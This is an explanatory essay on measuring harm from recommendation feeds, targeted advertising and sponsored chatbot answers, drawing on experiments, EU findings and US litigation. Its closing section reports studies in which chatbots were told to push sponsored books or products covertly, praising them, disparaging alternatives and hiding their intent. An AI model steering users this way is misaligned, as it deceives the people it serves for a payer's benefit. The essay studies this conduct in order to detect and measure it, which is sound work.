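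People in a second random group were paid $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, so scrolling today makes scrolling tomorrow more likely. Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how habits build up and fade, whereas the 22 minutes come directly from the experiment.

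Participants varied widely around the average. In *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%. The paper also points out that people can overuse a product and still gain a great deal from it. Participants had step-by-step help in the surveys to set limits that matched their own ideal, so a limit that users have to find in a settings menu would probably achieve less. The participants were adults, and short videos were less common in the year of the study than they are now.

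This is strong evidence that many people used these apps more than they wanted to, but it doesn't show how much of the excess came from the ranking. People might also overuse a chronological feed or a web browser, which has no ranking. An investigator could test the ranking's effect by randomly assigning people to a ranked or a chronological feed and then offering both groups the same way to limit their use. If people with the ranked feed set tighter limits or paid more for them, the ranking would be the likely cause.

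### What people would pay for everyone to leave

People may also stay on a platform because everyone they know is there. Asking a student how much money she would want to quit TikTok on her own then gives a misleading answer, because part of that amount would compensate her for missing what her friends are doing.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separated the two with more than 1,000 American college students. They used a method that gives participants a financial reason to state their true price, since the researchers might carry out their choices. They asked each student what it would take to:

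1. deactivate her own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed;
2. deactivate it when the other participating students at her university were being paid to do the same;
3. deactivate the accounts of all participating students, including her own.

TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave the platform while others stayed, and $39 to leave when others were leaving too. But they would have paid an average of $24 for everyone to leave. Instagram users wanted $47 and $37 in the first two cases, and would have paid $6 in the third. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for everyone to leave.

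In the researchers' model, the $79 gap between $55 and minus $24 measures the cost of being the one left out for four weeks. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked students who used a platform they wished didn't exist why they used it, and the most common answer was fear of missing out.

When the researchers repeated the exercise with map apps, people still wanted payment for everyone to give them up, which suggests the students weren't just expressing a general dislike of technology companies. Doubt that a mass deactivation would happen probably doesn't explain the results either. Students asked about Instagram gave it about a 45% chance on average, and those who thought it more likely were even keener on it. Selection is harder to rule out, because people willing to give up an app for a month may like it less than others do. Only 57% of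 those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% for Instagram, agreed to take part in the deactivation study.

A trap of this kind can form without manipulation. Bursztyn and colleagues show that it can catch rational people, and it could form around a chronological feed as easily as a ranked one. It still weakens the argument that people must be glad to have a platform because they use it every day. It also gives companies a reason to make staying away more unpleasant, for instance by notifying people about what their friends have just posted. An investigator could switch off such notifications for a random group and see whether its members would accept less money than other users to leave the platform while everyone else stays.

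### Asking before and after

A feed can also change what people want, so it matters when an investigator asks them what they want. She could ask at the start how they would like their interests, habits and opinions to change over the next three months, and which changes they would hate. She would then randomly assign them to feeds, record what changed, and ask whether they approve. Allcott and colleagues did part of this by asking participants for their ideal screen time. People given limits or payments later reported that their actual use was closer to that ideal.

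In an invented example, 1,000 people use a ranked feed and 1,000 use a chronological one. With the ranked feed, 300 people change in a way they had said they didn't want, and 240 of them approve of the change afterwards. With the chronological feed, 200 people change in a way they had said they didn't want, and 80 of them approve afterwards. The ranked feed does worse if judged by what people wanted beforehand, with 300 unwanted changes against 200, but better if judged by what they thought afterwards, with 60 people who didn't approve of the change against 120.

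Users' later verdicts can't settle this alone, because successful manipulation can produce approval. If a feed gradually persuades a man that doctors are liars, he will probably be grateful to it. In the simulations described earlier, researchers dealt with this problem partly by scoring recommendations against users' original tastes. But original tastes are an imperfect standard too. A woman who had never heard jazz couldn't have asked to become a jazz lover, yet few people would say that a feed wronged her by making her one. Her earlier wishes may also have come partly from years of using the same feed.

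When a user approves of how a feed changed his beliefs, an investigator can test that approval by showing him which posts he saw, how the system chose them and what he believed before, and then asking again. If he no longer approves, he probably didn't understand what he was approving of. The investigator can also ask again after he has spent several weeks away from the feed, or describe the change to people in a comparison group and ask whether they would want it. Each check has its own bias. Telling people that an algorithm changed their minds can make them resent the change, and people in the comparison group haven't had the experience they are judging. The most convincing evidence that a feed works against what its users want is a change they rejected beforehand and still reject after seeing the record. If someone opposed a change beforehand but welcomes it after full disclosure, the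 investigator should report both answers.

### Test accounts and donated data

All of these tests need willing participants, and some experiments would be too dangerous for them, such as steering depressed teenagers towards videos about self-harm to see what the feed shows next. An investigator can use test accounts instead. She writes a program that scrolls through the feed as an invented 13-year-old, watches every video about sadness to the end and skips the rest. A second account has the same age, location and settings but watches videos at random. If sad videos come to fill half of the first account's feed and 3% of the second's, the difference in viewing is the likely cause. She can run several accounts of each kind to check that the gap wasn't due to chance.

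Accounts run by a program are good at showing what a feed will do in response to a given behaviour, but they can't show how many people behave that way. A child might get bored, phone a friend or search for something cheerful. The program doesn't, so it may follow a feed's recommendations further than almost any real child would. The platform may also recognise it as a bot and treat it differently. The program can also miss the ways people actually reach content. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many observers had earlier thought that YouTube's recommendations led people there.

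In data donation, users give researchers a copy of their viewing history or install an extension that records their feed. Researchers can then see how many people had a run of forty sad videos, at what hour, and, if the users also answered surveys, how they felt that week. They can't easily tell why it happened, because a sad teenager who looked for sad videos and a teenager who was fine but whose feed supplied them could have identical histories. Donors also differ from other users. In the study by Milli and colleagues, 53% of participants were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. The study's extension also collected no advertisements or private tweets.

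Data donations and test accounts work better together. An investigator could take a donated history, have one set of test accounts repeat its first hour, and have another set do the same but skip the sad videos. She would learn from the donations which behaviour is realistic and how common it is, and from the accounts how the feed responds to it.

### The European cases

Regulators have begun to ask platforms for this kind of evidence. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to do either. Its press release, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission said that constant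 new content can put people into "autopilot mode". This resembles the impulsive self in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. The Commission also accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. TikTok called this account of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge it, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

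The Commission made similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram on 10 July and named the same four features. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission said that Meta had disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimising reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Slaughter and May objects that the Act neither prohibits nor defines addictive design, and that a recommender's purpose is to surface engaging content. Meta has the right to examine the Commission's file and reply in writing.

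Night-time use and frequent opening are still engagement figures, so on their own they have the weakness described at the start of this section. They are more informative than total minutes, because few parents or teenagers would plan for scrolling at 2 a.m. on a school night, but a child may also open an app fifty times a day to answer friends. Either company could learn much more from these figures by also asking young users when they had meant to stop. The Commission's case doesn't depend on such evidence, because it accuses the companies of failing to assess and reduce a risk.

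The Commission also said that people can easily dismiss both companies' time-management tools. This fits the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, who deliberately made their limits harder to override than those built into phones. They didn't test the two kinds of limit against each other, but a platform could do so at little expense.

On 6 November the European Commission added a preliminary finding about content. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when that is sadness, isolation or body image. Amnesty International had reported the same pattern in two studies of children who engaged with videos about mental health, according to Dittmer (2026) in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful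 ‘rabbit holes’*, quotes an official saying the investigation was "addressing a business model". TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

None of these findings is final. The November finding was the fifth preliminary one against TikTok, and Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) notes that the company had so far escaped far-reaching consequences. If the Commission confirms a finding, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

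### The American verdict

In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found that Meta's and YouTube's negligence was a substantial factor in harming a woman of 20. She had told the court that her addiction to their platforms began in childhood. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the judge refused a new trial in June and that both companies appealed in July. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial began.

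American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay. Separating design from content makes sense in court, but it complicates measurement. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the effect of a feature like autoplay depends on what it plays, just as refilling a bowl of salad does less damage than refilling a bowl of crisps. An experiment that switched off autoplay for everyone might find a small average effect and miss a large one among people whose feeds are full of videos they can't stop watching.

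The jury decided that two companies' negligence had contributed to one woman's injuries. It didn't have to estimate how many other users had lost control. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. Meta has since settled one, brought by two plaintiffs who also sued Snap, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*. The settlement avoided a trial in November, so no jury will weigh the evidence in that case.

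## Testing whether an advertisement works by misleading or exploiting people

Scrolling doesn't produce a record of what people wanted from a feed, so an investigator testing one has to ask them. An advertisement usually aims at a purchase, and advertisers already run good experiments to measure whether it caused one. These experiments don't show whether the advertisement was honest or misleading, but adding one more group of people would help considerably.

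### What a lift test measures

Lift is the extra purchases, or other actions, that an advertisement causes. To measure it, Facebook randomly divides the people an advertiser wants to reach into a test group and a control group. Advertisements compete for each person in the usual auction, but if the advertiser wins for someone in the control group, the software shows the runner-up instead. The control group therefore sees what it would have seen without the campaign. Code on the shop's checkout page counts purchases in both groups, whether or not the buyer clicked an advertisement.

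Many people in the test group never see the advertisement, because they don't log in or don't scroll far enough. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2016) corrects for this much as one corrects for people who don't use their assigned feed. It divides the difference in purchase rates between the groups by the share of the test group that saw the advertisement. If 0.8% of the control group and 1.2% of the test group buy, and half the test group saw the advertisement, it raised the purchase rate among those who saw it by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 percentage points. If 1.8% of them bought, 1.0% would have bought anyway, so the lift is 0.8 ÷ 1.0 = 80%.

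Many advertisers don't use a control group and instead compare people who saw the advertisement with people who didn't. For one retailer's campaign, this comparison gave a lift of 416%, while the randomised test gave 77%. The delivery system had shown the advertisement to people it predicted would buy. Rival bids also affected who saw it, since an advertiser bidding heavily for men leaves more women for everyone else. People who are offline also neither see the advertisement nor shop online. Comparing people of the same age and sex reduced the estimate only to 221%.

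In the published version of their study, which covers 15 campaigns, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019) conclude that non-experimental methods often fail even with detailed data about each user. In their 2018 draft, every method they tried was wrong by a factor of three in half the campaigns. *Close Enough?* (2022) repeated the comparison with 1,673 Facebook campaigns. For outcomes such as purchases, the median lift was 5%, and the better of two non-experimental methods typically missed the true lift by 57 percentage points.

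People who investigate harm can also mistake the result of targeting for an effect of the advertisement. A regulator may find that people who saw betting advertisements bet more than people who didn't, but the advertising system probably showed them the advertisements because they already bet.

Even a perfect lift test measures only how much an advertisement persuades people to buy, not whether it misleads or exploits them. Asking buyers whether they regret the purchase is of limited help. With a lift of 5%, 100 of every 105 buyers who saw the advertisement would have bought anyway. Even if the other five all regretted it, they would hardly change the average level of regret. An investigator should instead compare the number of regretted purchases in the whole test group with the number in the whole control group.

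### When two advertisements reach different people

Platforms offer advertisers A/B tests to compare how well two advertisements work. Meta's version randomly decides which advertisement each person may see. The delivery system then selects who actually sees it, favoring different kinds of people for each advertisement. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) found that different advertisements in a City of Detroit recruitment campaign reached different mixes of people. All 14 advertisements targeted Facebook and Instagram users aged 18 to 40 who lived near the city. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw the advertisements for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw the ones for patrol officers. The gap is small, but sex was one of the few characteristics the platform reported. Braun and Schwartz expect larger differences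 in the traits that the delivery system uses but doesn't disclose.

Their invented example shows how much such differences can distort a result. It has two kinds of user, poets and "quants", and two advertisements, one based on words and the other on numbers. The lifts are in arbitrary units.

| Advertisement | Lift among poets | Lift among quants | Quants' share of those who saw it | Lift the test reports |
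|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Numbers | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The words advertisement works better on both kinds of user, yet the numbers advertisement wins the test because the system showed it mostly to quants, who respond more than other users to either advertisement. Giving each advertisement its own control group doesn't solve the problem. Each lift would be correct, but for a different set of people, so comparing the lifts still wouldn't show which advertisement works better.

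In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) compared the groups within each of 3,204 lift tests and 181,890 A/B tests on dozens of user characteristics. The group averages differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations in 0.16% of comparisons for lift tests and 22% for A/B tests. Four of the five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time.

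Burtch and colleagues call divergent delivery intentional, because an advertiser wants to know how each advertisement will perform when the system delivers it as usual. That reason is fair for an advertiser, but not for someone who wants to measure the effect of the wording. Suppose a supplement company tests "may ease stiffness" against "ends knee pain for good". If the system sends the second advertisement to people in constant pain, who would have responded strongly to either, the false promise will seem more persuasive than it is.

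Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests where both advertisements had the same objective, targeting, budget, bidding and placement. Only three tests in their main sample met all these conditions, though they found 17 more by searching two years of records and ran another themselves. They don't claim that these settings eliminate the problem.

### Adding a corrected advertisement

An investigator can measure how much of an advertisement's effect depends on misleading people by adding to a lift test a third group that sees the same advertisement with a plain correction. For example, if an advertisement for running shoes falsely says "Proven to prevent knee injuries", the correction could read "No study has shown that these shoes prevent injuries."

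In this invented example, 1.0% of people buy the shoes without seeing the advertisement, 1.2% buy after seeing the original, and 1.05% buy after seeing the corrected version. The original adds 0.2 percentage points and the corrected version adds 0.05, so 0.15 points, or three quarters of the original's increase, depended on what the buyers weren't told.

Purchases are rare, so the test needs a lot of people. With 200,000 in each group, 2,000 people would buy without seeing the advertisement, 2,400 after seeing the original and 2,100 after seeing the corrected version. The correction would remove an estimated three quarters of the lift, with a 95% interval from about half to all of it. For an 80% chance of detecting that the correction reduced sales, researchers need about 78,000 people per group. For the same chance of detecting that the corrected advertisement still sells shoes, they need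 about 640,000, because that effect is only a third as large.

The correction also mustn't change who sees the advertisement. If the company uploaded the corrected version as a separate advertisement, the delivery system would find a different audience for it. A platform can prevent this by entering only the original in the auction. Whenever the original wins, the platform shows the original, the corrected version or the runner-up, depending on the person's group. Outsiders can't do this on Facebook, but with the shop's help they could put the correction on the product page and randomly choose which visitors see it. This would measure the correction's effect only on people who had already clicked.

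Sales may drop simply because the correction sounds like a warning, so the investigator should include a fourth version with an equally long but irrelevant statement, such as where the company designed the shoes. Some people won't read the correction, which would make the advertisement look more honest than it is. Asking everyone afterwards what they believe about the shoes and injuries would reveal this. If the correction puts off some customers but its candour attracts others, the test shows only the net effect.

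The choice of correction can bias the test too. A correction such as "The shop next door sells these for $10 less" might cut sales sharply even if the original advertisement misled nobody. The correction should therefore address only a false belief that the advertisement creates, and the investigator has to show separately that the advertisement creates that belief.

Some exploitation involves no false belief. A man trying to give up gambling may know the odds and still respond to an advertisement that arrives on payday. Correcting the advertisement's facts would not change his response, so the test would not detect the exploitation.

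### How US law defines a deceptive advertisement

American law judges deception by much the same criteria as the test with a corrected advertisement. Under its 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers an advertisement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and the misleading part is "material", meaning likely to affect what they choose. The agency doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived.

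Under the statement, an advertisement is deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable people, even if the typical person isn't misled. The statement gives no percentage. Advertisers aren't responsible for eccentric readings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and they may use obvious exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously. The agency restated in the Federal Register (2016) that it judges the "net impression" of the whole advertisement, so an advertisement can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true. Fine print may not correct a false headline, since many people read only the headline.

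The FTC can often decide what an advertisement claims by reading it, but for implied claims it may need evidence of how consumers understood the advertisement, such as expert opinion or a survey. Suppose the shoe advertisement never mentions injuries but shows a physiotherapist nodding at a runner's knee. An investigator could show it to 300 likely buyers and ask what, if anything, it suggests about the shoes. If 45% say that the shoes prevent injuries, some of them may already have believed this about running shoes. To account for that, the investigator could show another 300 likely buyers the same advertisement without the physiotherapist. If 15% of them give the same answer, the image accounts for an estimated 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23 to 37.

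The survey shows that the advertisement creates the belief. Proving deception also requires evidence about the shoes, to show that the belief is false, and evidence that the belief affects people's choices, to show that it is material. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, and generally presumes the same of claims about health, safety or cost. For other claims, it accepts evidence such as a reliable survey or a higher price for products with the advertised feature. Comparing what people choose after seeing the original or the corrected advertisement would be more direct evidence, because the FTC describes a deception as material if consumers would have "chosen differently but for the deception".

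### Reasonable consumers and personalised advertising

Personalised delivery makes it harder to say whose understanding counts. Suppose 2,000 people in a town of 100,000 would read an advertisement for a herbal tea as promising a cure for arthritis. They would make up 2% of a survey of the whole town, and the company could dismiss them as an insignificant minority. But such people tend to click on the advertisement, so the delivery system targets them, and the advertisement misleads 1,500 of the 4,000 people who see it, or 37.5%.

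Under the FTC's statement, when a company aims an advertisement at a particular group, such as children, older people or the terminally ill, the agency asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. But a delivery system doesn't label the groups it finds. The members of a group may have only similar past clicks in common, and the advertiser may never have asked to reach them. The survey should therefore sample people who received the advertisement, but only the platform has a full record of who they are.

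The advertisement may also vary from person to person. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, placed advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that asked people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week. He describes the test in an article reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's software offered him ten AI-generated variants, one of which began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", and an option to try them all and spend his money on whichever performed best, which he declined. An investigator can't survey readers of every variant if a campaign has thousands, but could draw a random sample of the variants people saw, weighted by views, and test those.

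### Advertisements matched to personality

Personalisation could also help advertisers exploit people by finding the appeal that each person resists least. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz et al., 2017) provides the best-known evidence. The researchers ran Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people, and used the pages people had liked to infer how extraverted or open to new experiences they were. A beauty retailer's advertisements, for example, showed a lively party scene to one audience and a quieter image to another. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than those that didn't.

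Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the advertisements they saw. Each combination of audience and advertisement was a separate campaign, so Facebook's system could have shown the quiet advertisement and the lively one to different people within the "introverted" audience, which would be another case of divergent delivery. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. Each advertisement did better in its own audience, which fits their explanation, but the system could have produced the same pattern by finding the most responsive people for each matching advertisement. The figures of 40% and 50% are therefore weak evidence about the effect of matching alone.

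Experiments with AI-written messages have avoided this problem by assigning messages in surveys, where no delivery system interferes. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write messages suited to particular psychological profiles. Across several experiments with 1,788 people in total, the personalised messages were more influential than the others. But a large political experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts the same year found no overall advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to individuals. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati and colleagues found that AI-written advertisements matched to personality did about as well as human-written ones. When the advertisements instead used general appeals such as authority and consensus, people preferred the AI-written versions 59% of the time. Good general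 persuasion may therefore matter more than personal tailoring. However, most of these experiments measured what people said about a message, which is an imperfect guide to what they buy.

To be exploitative, an advertisement must work through a weakness and leave the person worse off. Matching an advertisement to someone's personality doesn't necessarily do either, as when an extravert is shown a picture of a party. An investigator can test for both. Suppose a lender's advertisement says "Cash in ten minutes, before they knock on your door". The investigator randomly selects some of the people about to see it and shows them a plain version that states the total cost instead. Three months later, she counts the loans that people in each group wish they hadn't taken. If the original wording raises the rate of regretted loans by 0.1 percentage points among people without debts and by 0.6 points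 among people in debt, it does more harm to those already in difficulty. She shouldn't write such an advertisement herself, but replacing one that is already running exposes nobody to additional harm.

### Who receives the harmful advertisements

A delivery audit tests whether some groups receive more harmful advertisements than others. One method is to buy two advertisements with the same target audience, budget and schedule, and compare who the platform shows them to. The Detroit campaign amounted to such an audit, although it was meant to study recruitment. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), an advocacy report from the Center for Digital Democracy, argues that a system can steer advertisements towards teenagers without data on anyone's age. An auditor could test this by running two harmless advertisements, one in teenage slang and one in plain English, and comparing the ages of the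 people each one reaches.

Auditors recruit panels of users who share the advertisements they see, because buying advertisements doesn't reveal what other advertisers are sending. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) collected more than 32,000 advertisements from 132 people over three months. Older people and members of minority groups were especially likely to receive problematic advertisements, such as scams and clickbait. Advertisers had set no specific targeting for 22% of the problematic advertisements, so the researchers inferred that Facebook's delivery system had contributed to the imbalance. The size of the imbalance is uncertain because the panel was small.

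Auditors should report both the share of advertisements that are harmful and the number of harmful advertisements each person sees in a week. If older users scroll for twice as long as younger users, they will see twice as many scams even when the share is the same for both groups. The number is the better measure of their risk, while a difference in share between groups suggests that targeting or delivery is the cause.

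### When revenue sets the threshold

A platform also decides how certain it must be that an advertiser is fraudulent before removing it, and that decision affects its revenue. In November 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had projected that about 10% of the company's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it had counted many legitimate advertisements. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it.

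According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. If the software's probabilities are accurate, 19 of every 20 advertisers at that threshold are fraudsters and one is honest. Setting the threshold there implies that wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as letting 19 fraudsters continue. Victims of fraud would presumably set it lower. Below the threshold, Meta charged suspected fraudsters more to win auctions. Stone said this was meant to make them less competitive, and that testing showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. But Meta also earned more from each suspect advertisement that still won.

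Other documents connect enforcement to revenue more directly. One from February 2025 barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million over six months. Stone said that this figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. Another document put revenue from scam advertisements with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months, while Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to the document, leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy and said Meta fights fraud aggressively because neither users nor legitimate advertisers want it. The documents are good evidence that Meta weighed the cost of enforcement, but weaker evidence of the total amount of fraud, because Reuters saw a selection of them and Meta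 disputes the main estimate.

They also show why an auditor shouldn't rely on a company's own count of violations. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. Stone pointed to a 58% fall in users' reports of scam advertisements over 18 months, which may well reflect fewer scams. But reports also fall when people give up on reporting, and according to an estimate in a 2023 document, Meta was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

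Public databases have a similar weakness. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Japanese regulators had been searching Meta's Ad Library, which lists the advertisements on its platforms, to judge how well the company dealt with scams. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. Stone said this wasn't misleading because the advertisements disappeared from the platforms as well as the library. The deletions protected some users, but they also made the regulators' searches a poor guide to the advertisements nobody had searched for. A company would find it harder to influence the results from a panel like the one Ali and colleagues recruited, because it doesn't know whose feeds the auditors are collecting.

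## Testing whether payment changes a chatbot's recommendations

An auditor who collects advertisements from Facebook users can tell where each one begins and ends, but a chatbot may show no separate advertisement to collect. When our runner's chatbot recommended two pairs of shoes, a payment could have affected which pairs it chose, how warmly it described them, or which cheaper pair it left out, and the answer would still have looked like advice.

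Most methods for studying ordinary advertising don't work when the payment influences the chatbot's answer itself. A lift test withholds an advertisement from some people, but withholding part of an answer means writing a different answer. Investigators can't prepare a correction for a claim that the software words differently for each customer, and there is no separate advertisement to list in a public library. The chatbot can also steer people without saying anything false, by leaving out a good option.

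The investigator therefore has to compare whole answers and ask what the chatbot would have recommended if nobody had paid. This is easiest for someone who controls the payments.

### A bookshop with randomly chosen sponsors

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) built an online bookshop and chose which books had sponsors. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks and asked each to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 or Alibaba's Qwen3 235b.

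Whenever the chatbot searched the catalogue, the software returned the five books that best matched the request and randomly marked one of them as sponsored. On the search page, it marked two in every ten books and moved them to the top. Participants didn't know any of this, except in one condition where they were warned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books were labelled "Sponsored".

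| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
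| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The first column is easy to interpret because sponsorship was random. In a real shop, customers might choose sponsored products because the companies that can afford to advertise make better ones. Here the sponsored books were no better than the rest on average, so people who ignored the promotion would have chosen one about 20% of the time. When the chatbot tried to persuade people, 61% chose a sponsored book. If the promotion put nobody off, it changed the choices of about 41 in every 100 people, or roughly half of the 80 who would otherwise have picked a book without a sponsor.

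Random sponsorship also lets researchers compare how the chatbot described sponsored and unsponsored books within one conversation. When told to persuade, the chatbot wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one, and nearly always praised it more strongly. It also attached caveats to the unsponsored books or described them flatly. Salvi and colleagues found that these two tactics predicted a sponsored choice better than any kind of praise did. This is only a correlation, because the chatbot chose its tactics to suit each conversation and may have used different ones with customers who were easily persuaded. It rarely made outright false claims in favour of sponsored books, so a fact-checker would have missed most of the steering.

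The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot instructed to sell can redirect many choices, but weaker evidence about why. No group used a search page with equally enthusiastic descriptions, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the conversation and how much from good sales copy. Participants had also agreed not to look the books up elsewhere and were choosing something free, whereas a person spending $150 on shoes would probably check a review.

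The five models gave similar results, but only about 80 people used each model in each condition, which is too few to reliably detect a difference between two models smaller than about 22 percentage points.

### Labels and awareness

According to the study's summary, labels did not significantly reduce persuasion, but this does not show that labels don't work. The labelled condition had 5.7 percentage points fewer sponsored choices, and the published standard errors imply a 95% interval from about 12.5 points fewer to 1 point more. Labels may therefore have had no effect or a moderately useful one. The comparison is also not fully randomised, because the researchers ran the labelled and concealed conditions in February 2026, about two weeks after the other three. More than half of the people given both a label and a warning still chose a sponsored book, so the two together did not protect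 most people.

The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or steering, and asked those who said yes which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those books that were actually sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who had noticed nothing. In the ordinary persuasion condition, only 22.3% of participants said they had noticed something, but on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Overall detection accuracy was therefore 17.9% (0.223 × 0.801).

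Even with labels on the screen, accuracy reached only 35.1%. Some participants may have seen the labels and not thought of them as bias, so the figure probably understates how many knew that a book had a sponsor. A label reveals the sponsor, but not that the chatbot is talking down the other four books.

When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, it sold less, but its sales rate was still double the 20% expected by chance, and only 14.6% of participants noticed anything. A company worried about complaints might prefer this result to the higher sales rate of 61%.

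### What keeping the book shows about harm

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a $1 bonus. The researchers then told them the purpose of the experiment and which books had been sponsored, and let them decide again. In the three persuasion conditions, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points.

That fall was from a low starting point, since only 30% to 39% of participants, depending on the condition, had kept the book at first. If 35 in 100 kept it at first and 30 did so after the debriefing, about one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The other six still wanted the book after learning about the sponsor, which suggests that the chatbot had made many of them want it rather than just worn them down. Participants the chatbot had tried to persuade also kept their books about as often as those who had used the search page.

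Participants chose between their book and a dollar, both before and after the debriefing, but any harm would have come from missing a better book. Suppose a thriller is worth $3 to a reader and a history book is worth $6, and the chatbot talks her into the thriller. She will keep it both times because it is worth more to her than $1, so the experiment will record no regret even though the steering cost her $3. The choices of participants who took the dollar both times also tell us little, since they may have disliked their book or just preferred cash.

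The fall also doesn't prove that anyone was worse off. Some people may have given up a book they would have enjoyed because they resented the trick. The share fell just as far in the group with labels, which had known about the promotion from the start, so the debriefing must have done more than reveal which books had sponsors. It described the experiment as a study of manipulation, and that alone may have annoyed people.

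A better test of harm would show participants the same five books again after the debriefing, with the catalogue's own descriptions, and let them change their choice for free. A month later, the researchers could ask participants whether they had read the book and liked it. Real sponsorship would need its own test, because advertisers try to reach people who are likely to want the product. That could make the persuasion more effective and buyers less likely to regret the purchase.

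### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested what happens when people use a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals or writing a story.

 

The software picked a relevant product at random and prompted the model to work it subtly into its answers. The 179 participants believed they were assessing the chatbot's personality. About a third saw no advertisements, a third saw unlabelled ones, and a third saw answers with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner.

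Depending on the condition, between 67% and 88% of people shown advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer realised these were advertising. One participant thought the chatbot was "just giving suggestions". About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked it. Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertising as more credible and helpful than answers with no advertising, perhaps because naming a product makes advice sound more specific. When the researchers revealed what the chatbot had been doing, many participants called it manipulative.

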